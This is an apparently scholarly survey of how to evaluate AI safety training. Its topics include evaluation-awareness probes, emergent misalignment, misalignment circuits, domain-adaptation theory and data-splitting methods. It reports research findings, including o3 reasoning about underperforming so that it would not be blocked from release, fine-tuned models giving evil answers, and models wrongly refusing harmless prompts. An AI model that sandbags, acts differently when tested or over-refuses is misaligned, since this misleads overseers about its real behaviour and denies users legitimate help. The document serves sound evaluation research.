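Building tests from real conversations can reduce the effect of prompts that look staged. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 tests, 16 of which come from real use of OpenAI's products, with measures to protect users' privacy. Training on beneficial traits improved results on 14 of the 16, so the gains do not depend entirely on artificial-looking prompts. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 over all 53. If both figures are simple averages, the gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. The tests also differ in difficulty and in what they measure, so evaluation awareness may explain little or none of this gap. Still, 3.6 points is the safer guide to what users would notice.

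### Does a detector of tests detect only their format?

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to tell test prompts from real ones. Like the probes for harmful prompts, this probe may learn only differences in format. Test prompts may have long system prompts, lettered answers or tidy grammar, while real users write fragments and make typos. The probe could then succeed even if the language model does not represent that it is being tested.

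Directions made by comparing two sets of prompts have the same weakness if the sets differ in format. A researcher could check by rewriting test questions as casual messages and real users' questions as benchmark items. If the probe's classifications followed the format, it would be detecting layout. But rewriting a test may also make it less recognizable as a test, so the researcher would need to check separately whether the model treats each version as a test.

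One OpenAI experiment largely answers the objection for what models write in their reasoning. In one version of the deployment scenario, o3 learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release. In the other version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. Both versions used the same format and included a statement that the model was in an evaluation, but reasoning about evaluation increased during training only in the first, where o3 had a reason to underperform. This shows that such reasoning responds to incentives, not just to the prompt's format. The result comes from only one scenario, and we can't infer from it what a probe on the same model would have detected.

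The objection matters more for claims about what models know than for safety scores. Suppose a model has no concept of a test but is more careful when a prompt contains a long system prompt and a neatly described dilemma. A developer would be wrong to say that the model was aware of the test or gaming it, but its score on honeypots would still be too high because real situations seldom have that format.

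## Measuring how close a test set lies to the training data

None of the alignment-training experiments measured how close the test scenarios were to the training data inside the model, but researchers have measured this for training that does harm. A safe chat model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, by accident. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports can also produce it.

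These models give harmful answers to some questions far more often than to others. If a measurement made before training can predict which questions those are, a similar measurement might show how much a held-out safety score depends on how close the test set is to the training data.

### Distance from the training prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried such a forecast with six chat models and four harmful training sets, in 12 combinations. Their 822 test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept only prompts that a model could answer in an evil way, which they checked by telling a small model to be evil and scoring its replies. For each combination, they then took four steps:

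1. They ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the training prompts. They recorded the activations of one middle layer at each prompt's last token and averaged them to find the centre of the training data.
2. They ran the same model on each test prompt and measured its distance from the centre as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the harmful data, had it answer the test prompts, and had GPT-5.4 score each answer from 0 to 100 for evilness.
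4. They sorted the test prompts by distance, put them in groups of at most 20, and compared the groups' distances with their average scores.

Groups of prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between a group's distance from the training data and how evil its answers were averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. For the original models it averaged −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that already drew bad answers.

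The correlation of −0.73 is between averages over 20 prompts, which remove most of the noise, so the relationship is much looser for single prompts. If distance and evilness had a correlation of only −0.22 across individual prompts, and the rest of the variation were random, the group averages would have a correlation of about −0.7. The forecast is therefore useful for comparing sets of prompts, but much less useful for judging one prompt. Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers gave similar results.

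Closeness could also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie nearer the centre, and they give a model more room to give evil answers. However, the correlation also appeared for insecure code, which did not have this problem.

Li and colleagues also tested four of the models without fine-tuning, using a system prompt that told them to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same four models after training on insecure code. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from giving the model an evil persona. But the correlations with the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma. Olmo's correlation was as strong with the evil prompt as with fine-tuning, so at least for that model, distance may partly measure how easily a prompt draws an evil answer from any model inclined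 to be evil.

The choice of distance metric also matters. For Gemma trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign. Gemma's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in size, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in size.

### New subjects, new formats and new wording

Li and colleagues also rewrote some training sets without changing their content. For example, they turned false advice about exercise, dietary supplements and blood donation into a small program that applies the same false rule. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower when the data was in code format than when it was conversational. The test questions were also conversational, so the training format that more closely resembled the test produced more misalignment.

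*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the subject of the training data from its task, such as tutoring or critique. Misalignment remained substantial when the subject changed and the task stayed the same, but it dropped sharply when the task changed, even when the subjects were similar. Many held-out safety tests change the subject and keep the task. For example, if a model is trained on requests about weapons and then tested for refusal on requests about fraud, both sets consist of short requests for help followed by a refusal or an answer, so the test may be closer to the training data than its new subject suggests.

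Distance did not predict evilness across rewordings of the same question. When Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions 100 times each, the correlation between distance and evilness was −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07 on the three models they tried. Adding random tokens to the end of a prompt gave similar results, even though those tokens could change the answers greatly. A direction fitted to the evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it requires answers from the model *after* harmful training, so it cannot replace a forecast made beforehand. Distance from the centre is therefore a poor guide to which of several paraphrases makes the cleanest test item.

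### Overlap with the directions the training data covers

A centre does not show how the training prompts are spread around it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured this spread by finding the directions along which the training prompts' activations vary most. They then calculated how much of each test prompt's activations lies in the space those directions span.

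Suppose the training prompts vary only in the first two of three dimensions, and a test prompt sits at (3, 4, 12) relative to their centre. The vector from the centre to the test prompt has length 13, and its part within the training space, (3, 4, 0), has length 5. The overlap is 5/13, or about 0.38.

The team tested whether this overlap, measured before fine-tuning, predicts how fine-tuning changes the model's response to a prompt. For every prompt, they calculated the shift in activations by subtracting the values before fine-tuning from those after it. They then approximated each test prompt's shift using the main directions of the training prompts' shifts. With 128 directions and last-token activations, the cosine similarity between the approximated and actual shifts averaged about 0.7 to 0.9. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the test prompts' activations in much the same directions as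 those of the training prompts.

Test prompts with more overlap had shifts that were easier to rebuild. The team fitted a curve to predict this similarity from the overlap. The table gives the share of the variation in similarity that the curve explained, averaged over three experiments. As a control, the team replaced the training directions with random ones.

| Layer | Activations | 128 training directions | 128 random directions |
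|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Last token of the prompt | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| 64 (the last) | Last token of the prompt | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 32 | Average over the prompt | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| 64 (the last) | Average over the prompt | 17.7% | 1.0% |

The control shows that projecting onto just any 128 directions does not produce the result. But it is fairly easy to beat, because random directions probably capture a small and nearly constant share of every prompt. A harder control would use the main directions of an unrelated set of prompts, which would show whether the harmful training data matters or any ordinary text would do. The strong figure also depends on choosing the middle layer and the last token, and all three experiments used Qwen models.

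The outcome measured here is a change in activations, which does not necessarily lead to a harmful answer. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues used the test prompts' activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmful the answers would be, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. That analysis did not use the overlap with the training data, so nobody has yet shown that the overlap predicts behaviour.

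### Do the misaligned models share a mechanism?

If different harmful datasets change the same parts of a model, a fault learned from one could appear on tests designed for another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three copies of Qwen2.5 3B trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 *attention heads*, the components that carry information between tokens, by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards misalignment.

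Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
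| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads therefore contribute to the behaviour, but replacing them did not remove it. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also started from the same model, and all three datasets consist of conversational advice.

Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions had much less in common when the training data differed in format. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A mechanism shared by three sets of bad advice may thus be specific to advice, and a test that seems independent because its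 subject differs from that of the training data may still depend on that data.

### How solid is the effect?

Unreliable behaviour cannot be forecast reliably. Earlier studies reported that a little good data reverses emergent misalignment, and in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found the same. About 40 examples of sound financial advice realigned a model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work treated as a sign that misalignment was starting, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

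Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates also depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the score that counts as misaligned. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Li and colleagues avoid relying on a few questions by using a large set of prompts, but they still reduce every kind of misbehaviour to one evilness score.

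### From harmful training to safety training

By analogy, safety training should have its largest effect on prompts whose internal representations are already close to those of the training data. A held-out test made of these prompts would then overstate the improvement users would see on more distant ones. This could happen even without a shortcut, if the model learned the intended concept but applied it less reliably to prompts further from its training examples.

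The analogy could fail because Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, while developers also train safety with reinforcement learning. It could also fail because emergent misalignment may consist partly of forgetting earlier safety training, and forgetting may not spread in the same pattern as learning. No study in this line of work has repeated the distance measurement on refusal or honesty training and checked it against held-out scores.

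The closest direct evidence is about wrongful refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines what remains of harmful training requests after the harmful part is removed, such as descriptions of harmless events and ways of asking for help. Models trained to refuse the full requests often refused these harmless remnants too, though less often when the wording was further from the training requests. Among ordinary harmless questions, the models disproportionately refused those whose activations were closest to those of the remnants. Closeness predicted the effect of safety training here because the models had learned a shortcut, treating harmless features of the training requests as cues to refuse.

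There is also a theoretical reason to expect overlap to matter in safety training. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on trick questions, hoping the models would learn to recognize disguised harmful requests. Using a simplified linear model of the activations, they proved a limit on how much a new disguise can change a request's representation. The limit has one term for change along directions covered in training and another for change outside them. Training can reduce the first term but may not affect the second. When overlap is low, the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will handle a new disguise, although it still might. The team did not measure these quantities and offers the result as a qualitative explanation.

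### A bound on the error in a new domain

The general theory of training on one kind of data and testing on another is older than language models. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier *h* trained on a source domain, S, and used on a target domain, T. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, they proved that

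ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

Here ε<sub>S</sub> and ε<sub>T</sub> are the classifier's error rates in the two domains. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. The joint error λ is the lowest total error that a single classifier of that type can achieve on the two domains.

The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ.

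1. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which *h* and *h*\* disagree in the target domain.
2. By the definition of *d*, this disagreement rate is at most ½ *d* higher than in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, *h* and *h*\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors.

The two errors of *h*\* sum to λ, so adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a divergence of 0.1 and a joint error of 3%, the target error is at most 2% + 5% + 3% = 10%.

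The divergence *d* counts a difference between the source and target prompts only if some classifier of the chosen type can detect it, so it leaves out many differences. Ben-David and colleagues restricted it this way because counting every possible difference would make the bound needlessly loose and impossible to estimate from samples.

The joint error, λ, accounts for disagreement about the labels. Suppose two services receive the same prompts, and 20% of these mention weapons harmlessly. One service labels those prompts "block" and the other labels them "allow". The divergence is zero, but any classifier must be wrong about each of those prompts for one of the services, so λ is at least 0.20. Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that such a term is unavoidable in bounds of this kind.

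### The proxy distance

A developer can estimate the divergence with a simpler calculation, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had already described. Take equal numbers of training and test prompts, record their activations, and train a classifier to tell which set each prompt came from. If *e* is its error rate on prompts kept back for the purpose, the *proxy distance* is

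2(1 − 2*e*)

A classifier that can only guess has an error *e* of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, while a perfect classifier gives the maximum distance of 2. For *e* = 0.10, the distance is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 1.6. The calculation requires only a record of where each prompt came from, not labels for harm or honesty.

The bound guarantees little for sets that are easy to tell apart. With 1.6 for *d* and the same source error and joint error as before, the limit on the target error would be 2% + 80% + 3%, or 85%. Even this limit would not be guaranteed, because the proxy can underestimate *d*. A better classifier might have separated the sets more accurately, and *d* concerns pairs of classifiers, which can pick out differences that a single classifier cannot.

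The proxy is more useful for comparisons. When Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize positive and negative reviews of other products and tested them on reviews of clothing, the more distant products gave higher error. But a comparison between *representations* shows how badly distance alone can mislead. In an earlier experiment, they trained a program on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on biomedical abstracts:

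| Representation of the text | Proxy distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Features chosen to behave alike in both domains | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection brought the two domains closer together by discarding information, including much of what the program needed. The distance between the domains is almost the same as with the best representation, but the error is more than twice as high.

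### What a large or small distance leaves open

A large distance does not prove that a test is independent of the training data, because any consistent difference in format separates two sets. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes trained to tell test prompts from real users' prompts labelled more than 94% of real prompts as tests when those prompts had the format of a benchmark. The proxy distance between the original sets would have been large, and format could have accounted for most of it.

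*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a direction in the activations separates prompts in the MASK honesty test from real conversations, with an AUC of at least 0.7 in six models. Random directions scored about 0.5, so the separation is real, but the format of MASK prompts could still be the cause. Format could also explain how classifiers recognized Kumar and colleagues' refusal tests and Fomin's source datasets.

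A small distance does not prove leakage, because the two sets can be close along either the intended concept or a shortcut. The calculation uses no labels, so it does not show which of the two the model relies on.

More elaborate methods also suffer from ignoring labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting, from unlabelled data, which of several models would do best on a new test set. Some compare distributions, and others use the models' confidence or their agreement with one another. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, nine of the ten had rank correlations above 0.8 with the true ranking. On CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not, the correlations ranged from −0.85 to 0.82.

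The methods failed most often where models relied on a shortcut. In the training data of CelebA, a collection of face photographs, most blond people are women. Models learned to use sex as a cue for hair colour and were confidently wrong about blond men. None of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7. The team also tried five of the methods on subgroups of another dataset without strong misleading cues, where they worked reasonably well. Such measurements therefore seem least reliable when models rely on shortcuts, which is when developers most need them.

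### Comparing the test with deployment

The distance from training data to test data becomes informative when a developer also measures the distance from training data to deployment traffic. If the test data is much closer, the test score is weak evidence of how the model will behave with users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares collections of attack prompts with ordinary user traffic. The average similarity between prompts within a benchmark was 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the measure, but only 0.057 or 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user prompts. If a developer trains on part of such a benchmark and tests on the rest, the test prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to the training data as ordinary traffic is.

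These overall similarities still mix features that affect the model's decision with features that don't. For a single yes-or-no feature, the proxy distance between two sets is 2|*p* − *q*|, where *p* and *q* are the shares of prompts in each set that have the feature. Suppose a detector flags prompts that contain alarming words and ignores all other features. The table gives invented figures for the harmful prompts in each set.

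| Feature | Training | Test | Deployment | Training to test | Training to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Alarming words | 90% | 88% | 40% | 0.04 | 1.00 |

A classifier that can use both features separates training from test perfectly, so the proxy distance is 2, compared with 1 between training and deployment. The detector does not use lists, however, and it catches 88% of harmful prompts in the test but 40% in deployment. From these distances, the developer would wrongly conclude that the test is stricter than real use. Only the row for alarming words indicates the drop in detection.

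A developer has to find out which features a model uses by changing them one at a time, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal sentences. For a probe, the developer can compare scores instead, because everything the probe uses goes into its score. If harmful prompts have similar score distributions in training and test but score much lower in deployment, the test set is too close to the training data in the features the probe uses. For a whole language model, the nearest equivalent to the score is a direction that changes behaviour when researchers add or remove it, such as the refusal direction, although a model may rely on several. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity used with lie detectors also compares scores instead of raw activations, but it requires labelled examples from the new domain.

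The hardest part is getting the right sample of deployment traffic. A developer can measure the distance to ordinary traffic from unlabelled logs, but the prompts that matter for safety are the rare harmful ones, which somebody has to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes no claim about the distance between benchmarks and real attacks, because attack prompts could lie far from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send. Samples drawn from logs also tend to under-represent the attacks that matter most, since a developer who searches with an existing detector will mainly find the kinds of attack it already recognizes.

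## Building splits that separate learned structure

Developers who lack a good sample of harmful deployment traffic can still choose more carefully which labelled examples to hold out. Models represent similar inputs close together, so a developer can withhold a whole region of the representation space from training and test the model there. Züfle and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 for hate speech detectors. Their *latent-feature split* assigns each cluster of similar examples entirely to either the training set or the test set.

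### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the task and record its representation of every example. The team used BERT and three similar models, and took the activations of a special token that summarizes the text.
2. Compress each representation to a few dozen numbers, because distances are less meaningful when there are hundreds of dimensions. (This step is optional.)
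3. Group the examples with *k-means*, an algorithm that places *k* centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
4. Assign clusters to the test set until it contains 10% of the examples, with the same proportion of each class as the full dataset.
5. Train new models on the remaining examples and test them on the withheld ones.

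Fine-tuning comes before clustering because it organizes the representation around features that the model uses for the task. Clustering representations from models that had not been fine-tuned produced much easier splits.

A change in class proportions between splits can hide a change in difficulty. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares jailbreak detectors on a random split, where 55% of the examples are jailbreaks, and on unfamiliar sources, where 97% are. A detector that flagged everything would be 55% accurate on the first and 97% on the second.

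The two variants of the method differ in how they choose the test clusters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, 300 harmful and 700 benign, in six clusters:

| Cluster | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| D | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| E | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| F | 50 | 100 | 150 |

A 10% test set with the right proportions has 30 harmful and 70 benign prompts. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT searches for a set of clusters with exactly these totals. C, D, E and F each contain more than 30 harmful prompts, so none of them can be in the test set, but A and B together match both totals. Exact matches are rare in real data, so the algorithm tries every *k* from 3 to 50, keeps the solution closest to the target, and makes up any shortfall with examples from another cluster chosen at random.

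CLOSEST-SPLIT is designed to keep the training and test sets as far apart as possible. It starts with the cluster whose centre is farthest from the others, skipping any that are too large, and then adds neighbouring clusters while they fit. If it starts with A and the nearest neighbour is B, the test set is again A and B. If the nearest neighbour is F, its 150 prompts don't fit, so the algorithm fills the 70 remaining places with the individual prompts closest to A's centre, 10 harmful and 60 benign. Some of these would probably come from the near edge of F, so this variant doesn't always keep clusters whole. It limits this by choosing the *k* that needs the fewest individual additions.

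SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT can pick clusters on opposite sides of the representation space, each surrounded by training data, whereas CLOSEST-SPLIT leaves a single larger gap in the training data.

### Results on hate speech

Züfle and colleagues tested both variants on 22,317 Reddit comments and on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab labelled hateful, offensive or normal. On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models had an F1 of about 82 (out of 100) for hate speech. On CLOSEST-SPLIT, F1 was mostly between 0 and 25. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT also lowered F1 sharply, but the size of the drop varied a lot with the random starting points of the clustering. On HateXplain, CLOSEST-SPLIT reduced performance to random guessing or below, because some models stopped predicting one of the classes.

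A model might fail such a test simply because its training set was too poor to teach it the task. To check this, the team set aside a random tenth of HateXplain before making the split. On that data, models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT training set did about as well as models trained on a random split. They had learned the task well enough for typical posts, and the failure was specific to the withheld region. (The check is not fully independent, because the team also used the reserved posts to choose training settings.)

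A split made with one model's representations was also hard for the other three, though slightly less so than a split made with their own. Developers could therefore use one split to compare several models. But the four models have similar designs and pretraining data, so a split made with BERT may not be hard for a current chat model.

No simple property of the text explained the difficulty on both datasets. On HateXplain, F1 dropped more when the test posts shared fewer words with the training posts (correlation −0.51). On Reddit, the drop did not correlate significantly with word overlap, only with the number of hate keyword categories that were rare in training (0.47). Splitting the data by vocabulary would therefore not have reproduced the result.

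Part of the collapse may come from ambiguous examples. With RoBERTa, one of the four models, the HateXplain test set was a compact group of posts with mixed labels, located between the normal and hateful regions. The design makes this likely. Fine-tuning pushes the classes apart, so most clusters should consist largely of one class, but the test set must contain a fixed mixture of all three. A compact region with that mixture will tend to lie near a boundary between classes, where people also find posts hardest to label. The check on reserved data cannot rule out this explanation. New annotators could label the test posts without seeing the original labels, to show how many of the errors were reasonable disagreements.

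### Refusal and honesty

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a latent-feature split of this kind to test refusal or honesty. The closest is probably *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026), which groups semantically similar prompts before dividing them but does not follow Züfle and colleagues' procedure.

Researchers more often group examples by a feature they can name. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistaken claims. It groups its questions into "trap families", which are variants of the same trap, and keeps each family entirely on one side of the split.

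*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures the effect of this kind of grouping on probes that detect hallucinations in answers to questions about scientists. When questions about the same person could appear in both training and test data, the AUC of one type of probe rose from 0.730 to 0.904, although no question appeared twice. A second type gained much less. On Mistral, the first type scored slightly higher than the second on a random split (0.867 to 0.846) but far lower when no person appeared in both sets (0.681 to 0.824), so a developer who relied on the random split would have chosen the worse probe. (The two types used slightly different split sizes.)

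Applying the full method to refusal would be fairly straightforward. A developer would fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, cluster its activations on all the requests, and retrain the original model without some of the clusters. Applying it to honesty would also require keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split, whether the model answers truthfully or lies. Otherwise the model could be tested on facts that appeared in its training data.

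### A shortcut can survive the split

A shortcut can still predict the label in held-out clusters. In the invented example, suppose every prompt in A opens with a stock phrase and no prompt in B does. If the phrase usually marks harmful prompts in the other clusters, a detector may learn to check only for the phrase. It would then flag all of A and pass all of B, classifying 20 harmful and 60 benign prompts correctly, for 80% accuracy on a test set made entirely of held-out clusters.

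This can happen because the class constraint applies to the whole test set. A mostly harmful cluster and a mostly benign one can together have the right class proportions and still preserve the cue that distinguishes the two clusters.

Reif and Schwartz (2023) proposed another method, which is one of 31 ways of dividing a dataset in Larson and Shah's (2026) software library *Splytters*. This method also clusters the data, but it puts the examples that have their cluster's majority label in the training set and the rest in the test set. A model that has learned only the most common label in each cluster will get every test example wrong.

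In the invented example, this method would test on the 10 benign prompts in A and the 280 harmful prompts in the other five clusters. Those proportions are very different from the ones in the training data, and with purer clusters the test set could be tiny. Larson and Shah's version therefore starts with the minority examples and adds their nearest neighbours until the test set reaches a chosen size, with class quotas if needed. This split was the hardest on three of their five text classification datasets.

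### What other splits hold out

Every way of splitting a dataset withholds some kinds of similarity and leaves others in place:

| Held out | How to make the split | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Leave out all requests about fraud, for example | Phrasing, format and source |
| Attack family | Leave out one method of jailbreaking | The underlying requests and their source |
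| Source | Leave out a whole dataset | Cues common to several datasets |
| Period | Train on older examples and test on newer ones | Habits that have not changed |
| Word distribution | Choose test texts whose vocabulary is unlike the training texts | Sentence form and layout |
| Combinations | Test familiar parts in new pairings | The parts themselves |
| Improbable texts | Test on texts that a language model finds least likely | Cues that also occur in unusual texts |
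| Latent region | Leave out clusters of a model's representations | Features that several clusters share |

Splits by category or attack can look stricter than they are if all the examples come from the same collection. Fomin points out that an earlier prompt-injection detector was tested on attack types held out of training, but its training and test data came from the same datasets, so it could still use the datasets' formatting.

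Time splits resemble deployment most closely, since a detector always has to handle attacks that people write after its training. Drug researchers use them for the same reason, training on past compounds and testing on later ones. However, the developer doesn't control what changes between the two periods, so some shortcuts may work just as well on the later data.

Likelihood splits test on rare kinds of text. Longer texts have lower total likelihood whatever they contain, so a careful version compares texts of similar length. Otherwise the split mainly separates short texts from long ones.

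Splits by combination are useful when stereotypes link two features in the training data. For instance, comparisons with terrorists often target Muslims, so a detector may recognize the insult only when it targets them. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, used language models to write about 364,000 posts in which each insult appeared equally often with every target. They trained Gemma 2 9B to find threatening phrases. Trained on ordinary posts, the model had an F1 of 73.8 on new ordinary posts but 56.6 on balanced ones. Trained on a similar number of balanced posts, it scored 76.1 on balanced posts and 73.0 on ordinary ones.

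The 17-point drop suggests that the first model had partly learned familiar combinations, though the artificial style of the balanced posts may also have contributed. The second model's score is more encouraging because the model broke the stereotyped links with almost no loss in performance on ordinary posts. Calabrese and colleagues also built eight tests with about 1,000 posts each. Some introduce new targets, some new expressions, and some both, so a failure better shows developers what the model could not handle.

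They criticize harder splits of existing datasets, including those of Züfle and colleagues, for lacking a clear measure of how training and test data differ. The criticism is fair, but tests with named changes cover only the changes that somebody thought to include. The two approaches work well together because a latent-feature split can find a region where a model fails, and tests with named changes can help explain why.

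### Matched pairs

No split can separate two features that always occur together. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is a question and every harmless one is a command, every training and test set drawn from it will have the same pattern. The developer needs new examples. The most informative are pairs that differ only in the property of interest, like the rewritten harmless prompts that Wang and colleagues used or the expectation-inverted statements of Ying and colleagues.

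*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives similar advice for probes meant to detect truth. It recommends training them on both compliant and deceptive answers where labelled examples exist, and varying which output symbol stands for the true answer, because a probe might otherwise learn the symbol instead of truth.

Testing on pairs also reveals differences that an ordinary split leaves in place. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied whether embeddings of a model's responses show which ones are safe. The split kept all responses to the same prompt on one side. Classifiers that saw only the prompt could still predict the safety label on some of the full collections, because some kinds of prompt draw unsafe responses more often. The classifiers performed near chance when the test used only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response.

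On two human-labeled collections with matched prompts, the direction from the average unsafe response to the average safe one separated safe from unsafe responses with an AUC of 0.588 to 0.738, depending on the collection and the embedding model. A classifier that used only 12 style features, such as length and punctuation, reached 0.561 on one collection and 0.640 on the other. Matching the prompts therefore removed one shortcut but left differences in how people or models write safe and unsafe responses.

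More elaborate matching can test for such leftovers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 sets of four prompts: one that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and a control for each. If the two refusal prompts were similar only because they shared a template, their controls should be about as similar. The controls were *more* similar than the refusal prompts at every layer, so the paper could compare the two kinds of refusal after allowing for the template.

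When a dataset contains pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, both members of a pair must stay on the same side of the split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe trained on such pairs. A random split often put one member in training and the other in the test, and the probe's accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, well below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. The leakage had lowered the score, apparently because the probe gave each test item the label of its near-copy, which was always wrong.

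### Artificially hard tests

A test can be hard for reasons unrelated to deployment. Züfle and colleagues think the scores on their splits probably underestimate real-world performance and advise against treating them as typical of it. An F1 near zero in a region chosen to be difficult does not predict how well the model will work for ordinary users.

Even hard splits can underestimate the error on new data. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared several kinds of split with newly collected samples. Random splits consistently underestimated the error on the new samples, and splits designed to maximize the distance between training and test data did so in four of seven cases. In one case, removing a component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on the random split but improved its performance on new text.

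*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), by contrast, reports that models trained on random splits did better on new samples than models trained on adversarial ones, in experiments on dividing words into meaningful parts. A training set with a region missing can produce a worse model, though this hardly happened with HateXplain. Developers should therefore use a hard split for evaluation and train the model they release on all the data, as Larson and Shah also recommend.

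A test set can also differ greatly from the training set without being harder for the model. Larson and Shah divided SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, so that a classifier could tell training sentences from test sentences with an AUC of 0.995. Their sentiment model's accuracy did not fall. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3, but the model handled short and long sentences about equally well.

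A developer can also search the many available splits for one that gives a convenient result. Larson and Shah varied the number of clusters in their version of the Reif and Schwartz method from 5 to 200, and the resulting drop in accuracy changed by a median of 15.9 points across 12 datasets. They recommend publishing the random-split score alongside any other, with the method, its settings and the random seeds. Choosing the split before seeing any results would also help.

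Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from four decades and concluded that whether test data should be random or adversarial depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A random sample of recent traffic is better for estimating how often users will see a failure, and a hard split is better for finding failures that the average hides.

### Removing the concept itself

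A strict split can remove the examples a model needs to learn the intended concept, which may have happened when Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench.

Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. They trained linear classifiers to recognize attributes such as "has four legs", then tested them on other objects. A classifier might succeed just by recognizing mammals, so they also measured how strongly success on an attribute correlated with its concentration in one broad category. The table gives results for one of the four image models, along with the average correlation. The score is F1 minus the F1 expected from random guessing.

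| Split | Score (SigLIP) | Correlation with category |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 0.37 |
| Similar pairs chosen by a language model kept in training | 43.7 | 0.36 |
| Objects with the closest neighbours kept in training | 42.8 | 0.36 |
| Whole clusters held out | 39.9 | 0.12 |
| Whole categories held out | 32.1 | 0.06 |

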